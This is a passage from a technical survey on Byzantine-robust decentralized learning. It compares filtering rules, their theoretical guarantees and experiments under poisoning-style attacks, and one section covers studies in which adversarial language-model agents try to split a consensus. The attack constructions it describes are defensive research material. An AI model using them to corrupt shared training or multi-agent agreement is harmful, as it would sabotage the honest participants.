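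With trimmed mean, averaging the models within either clique gave a classifier with over 80% accuracy, but averaging the models of all 20 nodes gave less than 30%. A neural network's loss has many minima, and the cliques had settled near different ones. The average of two good models can be bad because it lies between the minima, where the loss may be high. The low accuracy of the 20-node average therefore doesn't mean that individual nodes had poor models.

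The geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, failed in the same way. Plain averaging did not fail, so the single link could carry enough information for the cliques to agree. He and colleagues ran each setting only once, but a difference of more than 50 percentage points is unlikely to be noise.

The cliques split even though their data were alike. The bridge node receives one message from the other side and nine from its own. Suppose that, for one parameter, the values in its own clique range from 0.90 to 1.10 and the outside value is 1.05. The outside value survives trimming. After some averaging within the clique, the range might narrow to between 0.99 and 1.01. The same 1.05 is now the largest value, and the node drops it. As the values within a clique converge, a smaller difference is enough to make the outside message an outlier.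 Random batches create small differences between the cliques, and once trimming removes the outside messages, nothing pulls the two sides back together.

When the cliques have different data, the outside message is unusual from early in training. This explains the 50% accuracy in He and colleagues' digit test, where each clique had only five of the ten digits. A classifier that recognises those five perfectly and never predicts the others gets about half of a balanced test right. Adding a second, random link between the cliques left trimmed mean at 50%. This is consistent with the robustness condition, because each node still has at most one outside neighbour if the two links end at different nodes.

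He and colleagues measured the digit results using the average model of one clique, so a good result can't show that the cliques agreed. The CIFAR-10 test could reveal the split because it compared the averages within cliques with the average over the whole network.

### Agreement on which value?

Researchers have recently applied the same filters to groups of language-model agents, which exchange proposals instead of model parameters. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, had agents try to agree on a single number without a filter. The agents often failed even without attackers, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were timeouts or stalled discussions, and few came from attackers subtly corrupting the value.

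*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) added trimming. Fifteen honest agents, all running a small Llama model, had to agree on an integer between 0 and 50. In each round, a filter removed the $f$ lowest and $f$ highest of the other agents' latest proposals before an agent saw them, and the agent's language model chose its next number from what remained. Byzantine agents tried to split the group by proposing very high or very low numbers.

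On complete networks with two or four attackers and three levels of randomness in the model's output, the filtered agents agreed in all ten trials of every setting except one, where they agreed in nine. Without the filter, the success rate in these settings ranged from 0% to 80%. Setting $f$ too high did no visible harm on these networks. With $f = 6$ and no attackers, the filtered agents agreed in all ten trials, compared with six out of ten without the filter.

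These conditions favoured the filter. Every agent broadcast its proposals, so attackers could not send different numbers to different agents. The attackers also pushed towards extreme values, which trimming removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker proposing values inside the honest range could evade the filter. On a less connected network that still met the condition for agreement, the filter helped little because agents already agreed most of the time without it.

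A trial counted as a success if all honest agents held the same number at the end, whatever it was. The results don't show how far that number was from the honest average. Suppose nine agents propose 10 and six propose 40, with no attackers. The average is 22. With $f = 6$, the filter removes six of the 10s and all six 40s, leaving three 10s. The agents would probably agree on 10, and the trial would count as a success. Anand and Pappas drew the starting numbers uniformly, so the middle values were usually near the average and this bias would rarely be large.

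Nodes can also learn to agree without being accurate. In the digit test by Wu and colleagues, each node had images of only one digit. Nodes using Krum had a disagreement of about 0.000003, but their average accuracy was 17.45%, close to that of a model that recognises only one or two digits. Trimmed mean reached 91.72% in the same test. In another test, where every node had all ten digits, nodes that never communicated reached 90.24% with a disagreement above 0.1. Each had enough data to learn accurately alone, but nothing brought their models together.

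*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) instead uses tasks with objectively checkable answers. Because an attacker can lie about its own confidence, the agents assess the reliability of each message themselves, then filter and revise their answers. An evaluator can score both whether the agents agree and whether the agreed answer is right.

### Measuring disagreement during training

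The most direct way to check whether honest nodes can agree is to measure their disagreement. It rarely reaches zero while training continues, because gradients keep pulling nodes towards their own data. In the six-node example with trimmed mean, $f = 1$ and a step size of 0.1, the two groups settle at 2.73 and 3.27, with a disagreement of 0.074. Halving the step size reduces this to 0.020. With $f = 2$, the groups stay at 0 and 6, with a disagreement of 9, whatever the step size.

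An operator can separate these two causes by pausing the gradient steps and running only the filter for several rounds. If the nodes can agree from their current models, their disagreement should shrink towards zero. If it levels off well above zero, the filter is preventing some nodes from agreeing.

It also helps to measure disagreement within and between suspected groups. For two groups of equal size with mean models $\bar x_A$ and $\bar x_B$,

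$$\text{total disagreement} = \text{average disagreement within groups} + \tfrac14\|\bar x_A - \bar x_B\|^2.$$

A split network has a small first term and a large second term. Comparing the accuracy of the group averages with that of the overall average, as He and colleagues did, can also reveal the split. Accuracy by class helps too, since an overall score of 50% could mean mediocre results on all ten digits or complete failure on five of them.

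These measurements require models from across the network, and Byzantine nodes can submit false ones. Each node can also keep a local record of how often it drops each neighbour's values. With ten similar neighbours and $f = 1$, it should drop about 20% of each neighbour's parameters. If it drops nearly all the parameters from one neighbour in every round, almost no information is arriving over that link. The operator can't tell from the record whether that neighbour is an attacker or the only honest source of different data, but can use it to identify which link to investigate.

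## Estimating the remaining error and the number of attackers tolerated

Nodes may agree on the wrong model. Several theorems limit how wrong it can be, but each holds only up to a certain number of attackers. The weakest theorems guarantee a sensible result for some weighting of the honest nodes, and stronger ones bound the error relative to the honest nodes' average.

### Converging to some mixture of the honest losses

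For models with a single parameter, the trimming methods of Su and Vaidya and of Sundaram and Gharesifard reach a minimizer of some weighted mixture $\sum_j p_j f_j$ of the honest losses. If the losses are convex, this minimizer lies between the smallest and largest of the honest nodes' own best values, so attackers can shift the result only within that range.

In the earlier example with honest values 0, 2, 4 and 6, the attacker could move the consensus to either 2 or 4. If each of the four values minimizes its own node's loss, training with small steps can also settle near 2 or 4, although the average loss is lowest at 3. Both outcomes are consistent with the guarantee, which ensures that suitable weights exist but doesn't let the operator control them.

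No method can guarantee the equal-weight average, as Su and Vaidya showed, because an attacker can follow the protocol using made-up data. Suppose five nodes have data that appear to give estimates of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and one node is Byzantine. If it is the node at 8, the correct answer is 3. If it is the node at 0, the correct answer is 5. The nodes at 2, 4 and 6 are honest and receive the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same answer, which is wrong by at least 1 in one of the cases.

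He and colleagues also object that the methods in this line of work need densely connected honest nodes, that the theorems describe only what happens in the limit, and that nothing shows the nodes do better than they would by training alone.

### Guarantees for models with many parameters

Trimming can weight neighbours differently for each parameter, so theorems for larger models bound the distance from a target instead. Fang and colleagues compare three methods that use trimmed mean: BRIDGE, their own RESIST, and REDGRAF, a framework Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram published in 2025.

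| Method | Losses covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | Strongly convex, at least near each stationary point | With data from one source, the error shrinks as the data grow |
| REDGRAF with trimmed mean | Strongly convex | Models approach a region whose radius depends on the spread of the honest nodes' own minimizers |
| RESIST | Strongly convex | Models approach a region whose size depends on heterogeneity, step size and imperfect averaging |
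| RESIST | Polyak–Łojasiewicz | The loss approaches its minimum, up to a similar error |
| RESIST | Smooth non-convex | The gradient shrinks, up to a similar error |

Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the gradient is large wherever the loss is far above its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The class of smooth non-convex losses is the closest to neural network losses and has the weakest guarantee, since a small gradient does not imply a low loss.

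For strongly convex losses, REDGRAF and RESIST both converge geometrically, meaning the distance to the final region shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. More training therefore soon stops helping, and the size of the region determines the remaining error. In REDGRAF, this size is proportional to $r^*$, the radius of a ball containing every honest node's own minimizer. A single children's hospital can make $r^*$ large, even if all the other hospitals have nearly identical data. For a REDGRAF variant with three filters, the bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which multiplies it by about 350 for the 122,410-parameter network.

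If the honest nodes' losses all have the same minimizer, the REDGRAF region shrinks to a point. But Fang and colleagues note that the theorem applies to high-dimensional models only if the loss's condition number, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest, is close to 1. This is a severe restriction. RESIST also converges exactly when every honest node has the same strongly convex loss.

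Fang and colleagues prove separate results about performance on the underlying population, assuming that every node samples from the same source. Under this assumption, the statistical learning rate lies between that of a node training alone and that of an attack-free network with everyone's data. They leave open the case of different sources, pointing out that a theorem would first have to specify which average of the nodes' populations it is about.

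### A bound on the remaining gradient

Wu and colleagues allow heterogeneous data and cover any filter with a virtual mixing matrix $W$ and a small enough contraction constant $\rho$. They measure the squared gradient of the average honest loss at the honest mean model, which is zero at a minimum. In the long run, its average over rounds is at most

$$C\,(\rho^2 h + \chi^2)\,(1 + \Delta)\,(\sigma^2 + G_{\max}^2),$$

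where $C$ is a constant and $h$ is the number of honest nodes.

The estimation error, $\rho^2 h$, comes from discarding honest values and keeping false ones. The mixing error, $\chi^2$, comes from unequal column sums in $W$. Both multiply the differences between honest gradients, which are measured by $\sigma^2$, the noise from small random batches, and $G_{\max}^2$, the largest squared distance between one honest node's gradient and the honest average. Wu and colleagues note that momentum or variance reduction can remove the effect of the noise, which leaves the heterogeneity measured by $G_{\max}^2$.

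The factor $1 + \Delta$ accounts for disagreement. The honest nodes' disagreement stays under control if

$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{8\sqrt{h}},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how well $W$ mixes: one round of averaging with $W$ multiplies the disagreement by at most $1 - \lambda$. Below this threshold,

$$\Delta = \frac{12(1-\omega)}{\omega^3}, \qquad \omega = \lambda - 8\rho\sqrt{h}.$$

A complete network with equal weights has $\lambda = 1$, so with 100 honest nodes the threshold is 0.0125. In this network, $\Delta$ is 0 when $\rho = 0$, 48 when $\rho$ is half the threshold, and 10,800 when $\rho$ is 90% of the threshold. The guarantee is therefore almost useless for a filter that barely meets the condition.

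The $\sqrt{h}$ in the threshold comes partly from a cautious step in the proof. Wu and colleagues replace the largest squared distance between an honest model and the mean with the sum of all $h$ squared distances. These are equal only if a single node accounts for all the disagreement. If every node is equally far from the mean, the sum is $h$ times the largest squared distance.

A node that ignores its neighbours and trains alone can reach a point where its own gradient is zero, and the squared gradient of the average loss there is at most $G_{\max}^2$. A bound above $G_{\max}^2$ therefore does not show that communication helps. With very small steps and no batch noise, the theorem's bound for a complete network with equal weights falls below $G_{\max}^2$ only when $\rho$ is less than about a third of the threshold.

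The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. In the star network, where the hub's quadratic loss is lowest at 10 and the three leaves' losses are lowest at 0, training with small steps settles at 4 instead of the average, 2.5. The squared gradient at 4 is $1.5^2 = 2.25$, but the theorem's bound is about 3,700, even though $\rho$ is zero. Because this bound is above the benchmark $G_{\max}^2 = 56.25$, it does not show any benefit from communication, although the final squared gradient is lower than any of the four nodes would reach alone.

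### Which filters have a small enough ρ

Wu and colleagues list the order of $\rho$ for eight rules on a complete network. In the table, $\phi$ is the fraction of Byzantine nodes and $n$ is the total number of nodes. The last column applies to incomplete networks in general.

| Rule | Order of $\rho$ | Can meet the threshold | Doubly stochastic $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $1+\phi$ | No | No |
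| Geometric median | $(1-\phi)/(1-2\phi)$ | No | No |
| Krum | $n-f$ | No | No |
| Trimmed mean | $\phi(1-\phi)/(1-2\phi)^2$ | Yes | No |
| FABA | $\phi/(1-3\phi)$ | Yes | No |
| Centred clipping | $\phi$ | Yes | No |
| Self-centred clipping | $\phi$ | Yes | Yes |
| Iterative outlier scissor (IOS) | $\phi/(1-3\phi)$ | Yes | Yes |

FABA and IOS repeatedly discard the message farthest from an average, and the two clipping rules shorten large differences. Self-centred clipping is an earlier name for He and colleagues' ClippedGossip.

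Trimmed mean can meet the threshold on $\rho$ because its $\rho$ goes to zero with the fraction of attackers, and it equals the mean when nothing is trimmed. Krum and the two medians can differ from the mean even when every node is honest. Suppose five honest nodes on a complete network hold 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. All three rules return 0, which is 4 away from the mean, while the value farthest from the mean is 6 away. Their $\rho$ is therefore at least 2/3, above the threshold of about 0.056 for five nodes. Choosing a different $W$ does not help, because the two 10s could be at the nodes with the largest weights.

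For trimmed mean on a complete network with 100 honest nodes, one attacker and a single parameter, the most harmful attack makes a node discard one extreme honest value and average the other 99. This gives $\rho = 1/99$, or about 0.010, which is below the threshold of 0.0125. With two attackers, $\rho$ is 2/98, or about 0.020, which is above the threshold. With many parameters, the general bound on $\rho$ is up to ten times larger, which is too large to guarantee agreement even with one attacker.

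The orders in the table also leave out constants, which can be decisive. For IOS, Wu and colleagues prove

$$\rho \le \frac{12w}{1-3w},$$

where $w$ is the largest total weight of the neighbours that a node might discard. On the same network with one attacker, $w$ is 1/101 and the bound is 0.12, about ten times the threshold. The explicit formula covers a single attacker on a complete network only if there are more than about 9,200 honest nodes. IOS has the right properties as the fraction of attackers goes to zero, but the theorem has little to offer a network of ordinary size.

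### Performance on new data

A low training loss does not guarantee good performance on new data. The generalization error is the difference between the loss on new data and the training loss. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025) study this error in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*. They consider filters that have a contraction constant and a virtual mixing matrix, including trimmed mean, IOS and self-centred clipping.

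They find that Byzantine attacks increase the generalization error by an amount that depends on heterogeneity but not on the number of samples per node. If a hospital collects ten times as many records of the same kind, its own sampling error should fall, but the error caused by attackers remains.

Earlier analyses often assumed a fixed limit on the size of every gradient, which hides the effect of heterogeneity. Ye and colleagues remove that assumption but, like Wu and colleagues, evaluate the average of the honest models, which can be misleading if the network has split into groups.

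### The connectivity limit

Gaucher and colleagues replace $\rho$ and $W$ with a condition on the network itself. They study rules that filter the differences between a node's model and its neighbours' models:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i - \eta\,F_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a communication step size and $F_i$ approximates the weighted sum of node $i$'s differences from its honest neighbours. A robustness constant $s$ limits the error in that approximation:

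$$\Big\|F_i - \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)\Big\|^2 \le s\,b \sum_{j\ \text{honest}} w_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2.$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, $b$ is the Byzantine weight, and the sums run over node $i$'s honest neighbours. If those neighbours all hold the same model as node $i$, the right side is zero and attackers cannot move the node.

Let $\mu_2$ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest network. Gaucher and colleagues prove that if $2sb < \mu_2$ and $\eta$ is at most 1 divided by the largest Laplacian eigenvalue, one round multiplies the average squared distance from the starting honest mean by at most

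$$1 - \eta(\mu_2 - 2sb).$$

Averaging pulls the honest nodes together at a rate of at least $\mu_2$, and the attackers and the filter can undo at most $2sb$ of this. The theorem covers more attackers when $s$ is smaller. A practical rule that clips large differences has $s = 2$, and one that discards them has $s = 4$. A rule could reach $s = 1$ if it were given the identities of the honest neighbours, but Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can do so.

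A second theorem implies that no rule can have $s$ below 1. If $2b \ge \mu_2$, no method can be guaranteed, from $b$ and $\mu_2$ alone, to bring the honest nodes closer to their mean when applied once. The proof uses three groups of $m$ nodes, with every node linked to its whole group and to $k$ nodes in each of the other groups. One group is Byzantine, but the honest nodes do not know which.

Suppose every node in group 1 holds $x$ and receives $x$ from group 2 and $y$ from group 3. If group 3 is Byzantine, all the honest nodes already agree on $x$, so their error is zero and any movement would increase it. Group 1 cannot rule this out, so it must stay at $x$ whenever it receives these messages.

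Now suppose groups 1 and 2 are honest and hold $x$ and $y$, while group 3 is Byzantine and sends $x$ to group 1 and $y$ to group 2. Group 1 receives $x$ from group 3 and $y$ from group 2, so it must keep $x$. Group 2 must likewise keep $y$, so the error does not shrink.

With a weight of 1 on each link, $b = k$ and $\mu_2 = 2k$, which is exactly at the limit. For $m = 13$ and $k = 8$, each honest node has 20 honest neighbours and 8 Byzantine ones. Increasing $m$ to 100 gives each honest node 107 honest neighbours but leaves $b$ and $\mu_2$ unchanged. A large honest majority around every node is therefore not enough, because most of the additional neighbours belong to the node's own group and provide no information from the other group.

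### One attacker at a bottleneck

He et al. show that an attacker needs little power if the honest network has a weak point. In their example, a single link joins two equal-sized cliques, A and B, and one Byzantine node has a link to each clique. Every honest node holds either 0 or 1, and all the nodes know this.

In one world, A and B both hold 0, so the honest average is 0, and the attacker pretends to lead to another clique that holds 1. In the other world, A holds 0 and B holds 1, so the honest average is 0.5, and the attacker pretends to lead to a clique that holds 0. In both worlds, A receives 0 from one neighbouring clique and 1 from another, and it cannot tell which is real. Any value it chooses is at least 0.25 from the correct average in one of the worlds.

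The minimum error stays at 0.25 in larger cliques, even though the attacker's two links become a vanishing fraction of all the links in the network. The connectivity limit also rules out a guarantee here, since with ten nodes in each clique and unit weights, $\mu_2$ is at most 0.2, while $2b$ is 2.

For ClippedGossip, He and colleagues bound the remaining squared gradient by a term of order

$$\frac{b\,G^2}{\gamma^2},$$

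provided that $b$ is small compared with $\gamma^2$. Here $b$ uses weights that sum to 1 at each node, and $G^2$ is the average heterogeneity. In the dumbbell where one extra link nearly doubled the spectral gap $\gamma$, this expression falls by 71% for the same $b$ and $G^2$. They suggest $\gamma = 0.35$ and $b = 0.1$ as a setting in which their method is provably robust. The expression is then $0.82\,G^2$ before constants, so the theorem may not show much improvement over training alone.

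### How many attackers each theorem covers

A complete network makes the conditions easy to compare. With $h$ honest nodes, $f$ attackers and unit weights, $\mu_2 = h$ and $b = f$. The limit $2b < \mu_2$ becomes $2f < h$, so fewer than a third of all nodes may be Byzantine, as in the original generals' problem. Gaucher and colleagues restate the condition of Wu and colleagues as $8b\sqrt{h} \le \mu_2$, leaving out the constants of individual rules. For 100 honest nodes, this gives:

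| Guarantee | Condition | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, restated | $8b\sqrt{h} \le \mu_2$ | 1 |
| Discarding the largest differences, $s=4$ | $8b < \mu_2$ | 12 |
| Practical clipped sum, $s=2$ | $4b < \mu_2$ | 24 |
| Limit for any method | $2b < \mu_2$ | 49 |

As the network grows, the gap widens between the number of attackers covered by Wu and colleagues' restated condition and the number covered by the clipped sum. With 10,000 honest nodes, the restated condition covers 12 attackers and the clipped sum covers 2,499.

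Ordinary trimmed mean also fits the framework of Gaucher and colleagues on a complete network. Each honest node moves most of the way to the trimmed mean of its neighbours, so the constant $\kappa$ from *Fixing by Mixing* can replace $sb$. If each link has a weight of 1/99, $\mu_2$ is about 1.01 and the condition requires $\kappa$ to be below about 0.505. The formula for trimmed mean gives a $\kappa$ of 0.49 with seven attackers and 0.57 with eight, so the theorem covers seven attackers but not eight. Krum's formula never gives less than 6, so this argument does not cover Krum even without attackers.

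If the nodes only need to agree eventually on a value within the honest range, plain trimming works whenever $n \ge 3f+1$, which allows 49 attackers with 100 honest nodes. The same filter on the same network tolerates only seven attackers if the nodes must get closer to the honest average in one round.

On sparse networks, methods are best compared by how many Byzantine neighbours they tolerate per honest node. For the two honest groups of 13 in the example above, $\mu_2$ is 16. The practical clipped sum tolerates three Byzantine neighbours per node, and the limit is seven. The restated condition of Wu and colleagues allows none.

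All these counts assume that nodes wait for every message, which lets attackers stall the network by staying silent. Gaucher and colleagues show that nodes can proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most $b$. Their simplest bound then doubles $s$, so on the complete network the practical clipped sum is guaranteed to tolerate only 12 attackers instead of 24.

### Bias that accumulates over rounds

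The guarantee for one round does not carry over to many rounds, because each round starts from a mean that attackers may already have moved. Let $\delta = 2sb/\mu_2$, the fraction of the allowed Byzantine influence that is in use, and let $\gamma$ be $\mu_2$ divided by the largest Laplacian eigenvalue. With the largest permitted $\eta$, each round multiplies the disagreement by at most $1 - \gamma(1-\delta)$, so the nodes converge to a common value. Gaucher and colleagues bound the total squared shift of the mean by

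$$\frac{4\delta}{\gamma(1-\delta)^2} \times \text{the initial disagreement}.$$

For $\delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the bound is $0.8/0.32 = 2.5$ times the initial disagreement. If the nodes never communicated, their average squared distance from the honest mean would stay equal to the initial disagreement. The bound therefore allows the nodes to agree on a value farther from the honest mean, on average, than their starting values.

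A more precise version of the bound shows how this can happen. All entries are multiples of the initial disagreement.

| Rounds | Disagreement, at most | Squared shift of the mean, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Many | 0 | 1.97 |

The one-round theorem limits the sum of the two errors to 0.60. After five rounds, the nodes are close together, but the two bounds add up to more than 1. Gaucher and colleagues say that the sum exceeds 1 essentially when $\delta$ reaches $\gamma$, but this can happen at a smaller $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the simpler formula already exceeds 1 when $\delta$ is just above 0.1.

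On the complete network with 100 honest nodes, the practical clipped sum provably reduces the error in one round with up to 24 attackers. If the nodes repeat the rounds until they agree, the more precise bound stays below 1 only with six attackers or fewer.

These are worst cases, in which the attackers push the mean in the same direction every round and the filter always makes its largest possible error. The shift is also limited because attackers lose influence as the honest models come together.

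Additional rounds can still be worthwhile during training. With one round per gradient step, the bound of Gaucher and colleagues contains a heterogeneity error of order $G^2/(\gamma^2(1-\delta)^2)$. With enough rounds to nearly eliminate the disagreement before the next gradient step, the error is of order $\delta G^2/(\gamma(1-\delta))$. For $\delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, these are $6.25\,G^2$ and $0.5\,G^2$, ignoring constants. Disagreement left over from one gradient step lets attackers bias later rounds more, so the benefit of removing it quickly can outweigh the bias added by the extra rounds, although this requires more communication.

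### When the proof fails but the method works

A network that violates one of these conditions may still work well. For example, when the four honest nodes at 0, 2, 4 and 6 use trimmed mean against one attacker, with equal weights in $W$, $\rho$ is 1/3. This is more than five times the threshold of 0.0625, so the theorem of Wu and colleagues does not guarantee agreement. The nodes will still agree, because five nodes with one attacker satisfy $n \ge 3f+1$.

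Some networks can also reach agreement with more attackers than the connectivity limit allows. One example is a strip built from a triangle of honest nodes by linking each new node to the two most recent ones. The strip is 2-robust at any length, so W-MSR with $f = 1$ brings its nodes to agreement if none of them has more than one Byzantine neighbour. With 20 honest nodes, $\mu_2$ is below 0.13, well short of $2b = 2$. The nodes agree on a value within the honest range, though it may be far from the average. Gaucher and colleagues stress that their limit applies to guarantees based on $\mu_2$ and $b$. Guarantees based on other measures of a network might allow more attackers on specific designs.

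On the dumbbell without attackers, trimmed mean stalls but plain averaging succeeds, so the filter causes the failure. With a Byzantine node at the bottleneck, no method can reliably find the honest average, by the two-worlds argument, so replacing the filter will not help. The operator has to add links between the cliques or find another way to establish which neighbours are honest.

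## Testing the filters under attack

The guarantees are too loose to predict how much bias a filter will cause in a real network, so the bias has to be measured in experiments. Many experiments cannot reveal it because they give every node the same mix of data. Each node could then learn nearly as much alone, so its filter can discard most of its neighbours' messages and the model will still be accurate.

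### Designing a test that can reveal bias

The most important choice in these tests is how to split the data among the nodes. In 2022, Wu and colleagues gave each of ten honest nodes images of only one digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added two Byzantine nodes. A node that trains alone on such data labels every image as the same digit and scores about 10%. Any accuracy above that must come from other nodes' data, so accuracy roughly indicates how many nodes' data reached the model.

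In a repeat of the tests with the digits spread evenly, nodes training alone scored 90.24%, and plain averaging without attackers scored 91.71%. Communication could add only about 1.5 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a good filter from a bad one.

In the CIFAR-10 dumbbell test, nodes settled near different minima. This could not happen when Wu and colleagues trained a linear classifier with a penalty on large parameters, because the average loss then has a single minimum. If the nodes agree on an inaccurate model after enough training, the likely cause is bias.

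The network should be sparse, because plain averaging has no bias on a complete network with equal weights. It helps to compare two sparse networks, one where all honest nodes have the same number of honest neighbours and one where the number varies.

Accuracy and disagreement together still do not measure how far the nodes are from the right answer. For tests of averaging alone, Gaucher and colleagues use the ratio

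$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|x_i^t - \bar x^0\|^2}{\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \|x_i^0 - \bar x^0\|^2},$$

where $\bar x^0$ is the honest mean at the start. A ratio above 1 means that the nodes would have done better alone. In training, the target is the model that minimizes the average honest loss. With a convex loss, an experimenter can find it beforehand by training on all the honest data in one place.

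Finally, testing a filter requires a control run with the same filter and trimming number but no attack. Without one, it is hard to separate the harm done by the attackers from that done by the filter.

### What the attackers send

Six attacks cover most of the weaknesses discussed so far. In the table, $\bar x_i$ is the weighted mean of the models that node $i$ receives from honest neighbours, $b_i$ is the total weight of its Byzantine neighbours, and the sum runs over its honest neighbours.

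| Attack | Message to node $i$ | Weakness it probes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping | $-\bar x_i$ | A steady pull in one direction |
| Isolation | The value that makes the weighted average equal $x_i$ | Loss of the neighbours' information |
| Sample-duplicating | A copy of a random honest neighbour's model | Discarding honest messages when none is false |
| A little is enough (ALIE) | $\mu_i - z\sigma_i$ | Accepting false values within the honest spread |
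| Dissensus | $x_i - \frac{\varepsilon}{b_i}\sum_k w_{ik}(x_k - x_i)$ | Slow agreement on sparse networks |
| Spectral heterogeneity | $x_i + \zeta_i a_i$ | A bottleneck between two groups |

In ALIE, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest models, calculated separately for each parameter, and $z$ sets how far from the mean the attackers' models are. He and colleagues choose $z$ with a formula that depends on the numbers of honest and Byzantine nodes. For ten honest nodes and two attackers, the formula gives a $z$ of essentially zero, so the attackers would send the honest mean. A filter reported to withstand ALIE may therefore have faced only a very weak attack.

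He and colleagues designed the dissensus attack for networks without a server. If node $i$ uses plain averaging, substituting the false message gives

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k w_{ik}(x_k - x_i).$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ the node does not move, which is also the aim of the isolation attack. With a larger $\varepsilon$ it moves away from its neighbours. In the first example, node P holds 0 and has an honest neighbour Q at 6 and a Byzantine neighbour Z. P weights all three values by 1/3. Z sends $-6$ to keep P at 0, or $-9$ to push it to $-1$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, Z sends $-0.3$, which hardly slows P's move towards Q but is much closer to P's own value than Q's 6.

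On a complete network with equal weights, these pushes cancel across the honest nodes, so plain averaging still recovers the correct mean, as He and colleagues point out. The attack therefore measures the extra difficulty that a sparse network creates.

Gaucher and colleagues consider dissensus short-sighted, because it increases the differences between neighbours only in the next round. Their spectral heterogeneity attack increases the differences that take longest to disappear. Let $e$ be the eigenvector of the honest network's Laplacian that belongs to $\mu_2$, scaled to length 1. Its entries are typically positive on one side of the network's weakest division and negative on the other. The direction of the attack is

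$$a_i = e_i \sum_j e_j x_j,$$

and $\zeta_i$ sets its strength.

On the line P–Q–R with the values 0, 6 and 3, this gives pushes in the proportions $-1.5$, 0 and 1.5, which drive the two ends apart. Dissensus would give pushes in the proportions $-6$, 9 and $-3$, the largest of them on Q. But one round of Metropolis-Hastings averaging eliminates the pattern in which Q differs from both ends, and this removes much of the Dissensus push.

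### Ten nodes with one digit each

Wu and colleagues tested the first four attacks on a two-castle network of ten honest and two Byzantine nodes. The table gives the honest nodes' average accuracy, in percent, when each node had data for only one digit. IOS is Wu and colleagues' rule for discarding outliers.

| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping | Isolation | Sample-duplicating | ALIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
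| Plain averaging | 91.7 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 91.7 | 91.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.7 | 72.0 | 58.5 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| Krum | 17.5 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 29.2 | 82.6 |
| IOS | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 82.8 |

Trimmed mean's filter seems to have been switched off in the runs without attack, so its 91.7% accuracy there probably isn't evidence that discarding honest neighbours is harmless. On a random network in the same study, trimmed mean and another discarding rule, FABA, had identical results without attack, with an accuracy of 91.61% and a disagreement of 0.0000005, as they would if both had a trimming number of zero and averaged everything. If so, the fall from 91.7% to 72.0% or 58.5% combines the effect of the attack with the effect of turning the filter on.

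The sample-duplicating attack is closer to a fair control, because the attackers send only copies of honest models. Plain averaging lost almost nothing under this attack, while trimmed mean lost 4.5 points. Most of that loss must come from the filter, which discards some honest values while keeping copies of others.

Isolation did the most damage to trimmed mean, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the number of honest messages it discards. The position of the false value also matters. Take a parameter that is useful only for recognising one digit. A node and three honest neighbours hold 0, and a fourth honest neighbour, the one with that digit, holds 10. The attacker sends $-10$ to cancel the 10 in an equal-weight average. With $f = 1$, trimmed mean drops the $-10$ and the 10, and the node stays at 0. If the attacker had sent 20 instead, the filter would have dropped the 20 and one of the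 0s, kept the 10, and moved the node to 2.5, close to the honest average of 2. Trimmed mean scored 90.1% when the attackers sent random noise around the neighbours' mean, which falls on either side.

The disagreement under isolation was only about 0.000002, so the honest nodes had not become isolated. They agreed almost perfectly on a model that misclassified about four in ten images, so the failure came from bias. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median also failed, but with a disagreement above 0.1 and accuracies of 33.4% and 10.0%, respectively.

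Sign-flipping can bias trimmed mean even when the filter catches every false value. If a node holds 2.0 and its honest neighbours hold 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2, the attacker sends $-2.0$. The node drops the lowest and highest values, $-2.0$ and the honest 2.2, and moves to 1.95. A parameter near $-2$ would move to about $-1.95$ in the same way, so the attack pulls the whole model towards zero each round. This probably explains why trimmed mean also did poorly when the digits were evenly spread, scoring 86.1%, about four points below nodes that never communicated.

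Krum's 17.5% score can be explained without an attacker. Krum keeps a single model, so each round carries forward what one node learned from one digit and discards the other nodes' latest gradient steps. With evenly spread data, Krum scored 90.7%, only 0.5 percentage points above nodes training alone and about a third of the gain from plain averaging.

Krum's accuracy in the table is surprisingly high under ALIE, at 82.6%, almost five times its accuracy without attack. An ALIE message lies near the mean of the honest models, which makes it close to all of them, so Krum tends to select it. Krum then receives an approximate average of the honest models, which it does not compute itself. On the random network, ALIE raised Krum's accuracy from 19.7% to 63.8% in the same way.

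Plain averaging beat all three filters under the sample-duplicating and ALIE attacks, by about 8 to 13 points under ALIE, but it failed completely under the isolation attack. Filtering could therefore do more harm than averaging all neighbours if every attack is subtle, but a node cannot ensure that attackers will use only subtle attacks.

Wu and colleagues report single values with no measure of spread. However, the two largest failures of trimmed mean also occur on the random network, where accuracy is 71.0% under sign-flipping and 54.5% under isolation, so they are not limited to the two-castle graph.

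### Why a clumsy attack flatters a filter

Gaucher and colleagues warn that a badly designed attack makes trimming rules look better than they are. The filter removes the false messages and keeps the honest ones, so training proceeds as if there had been no attack.

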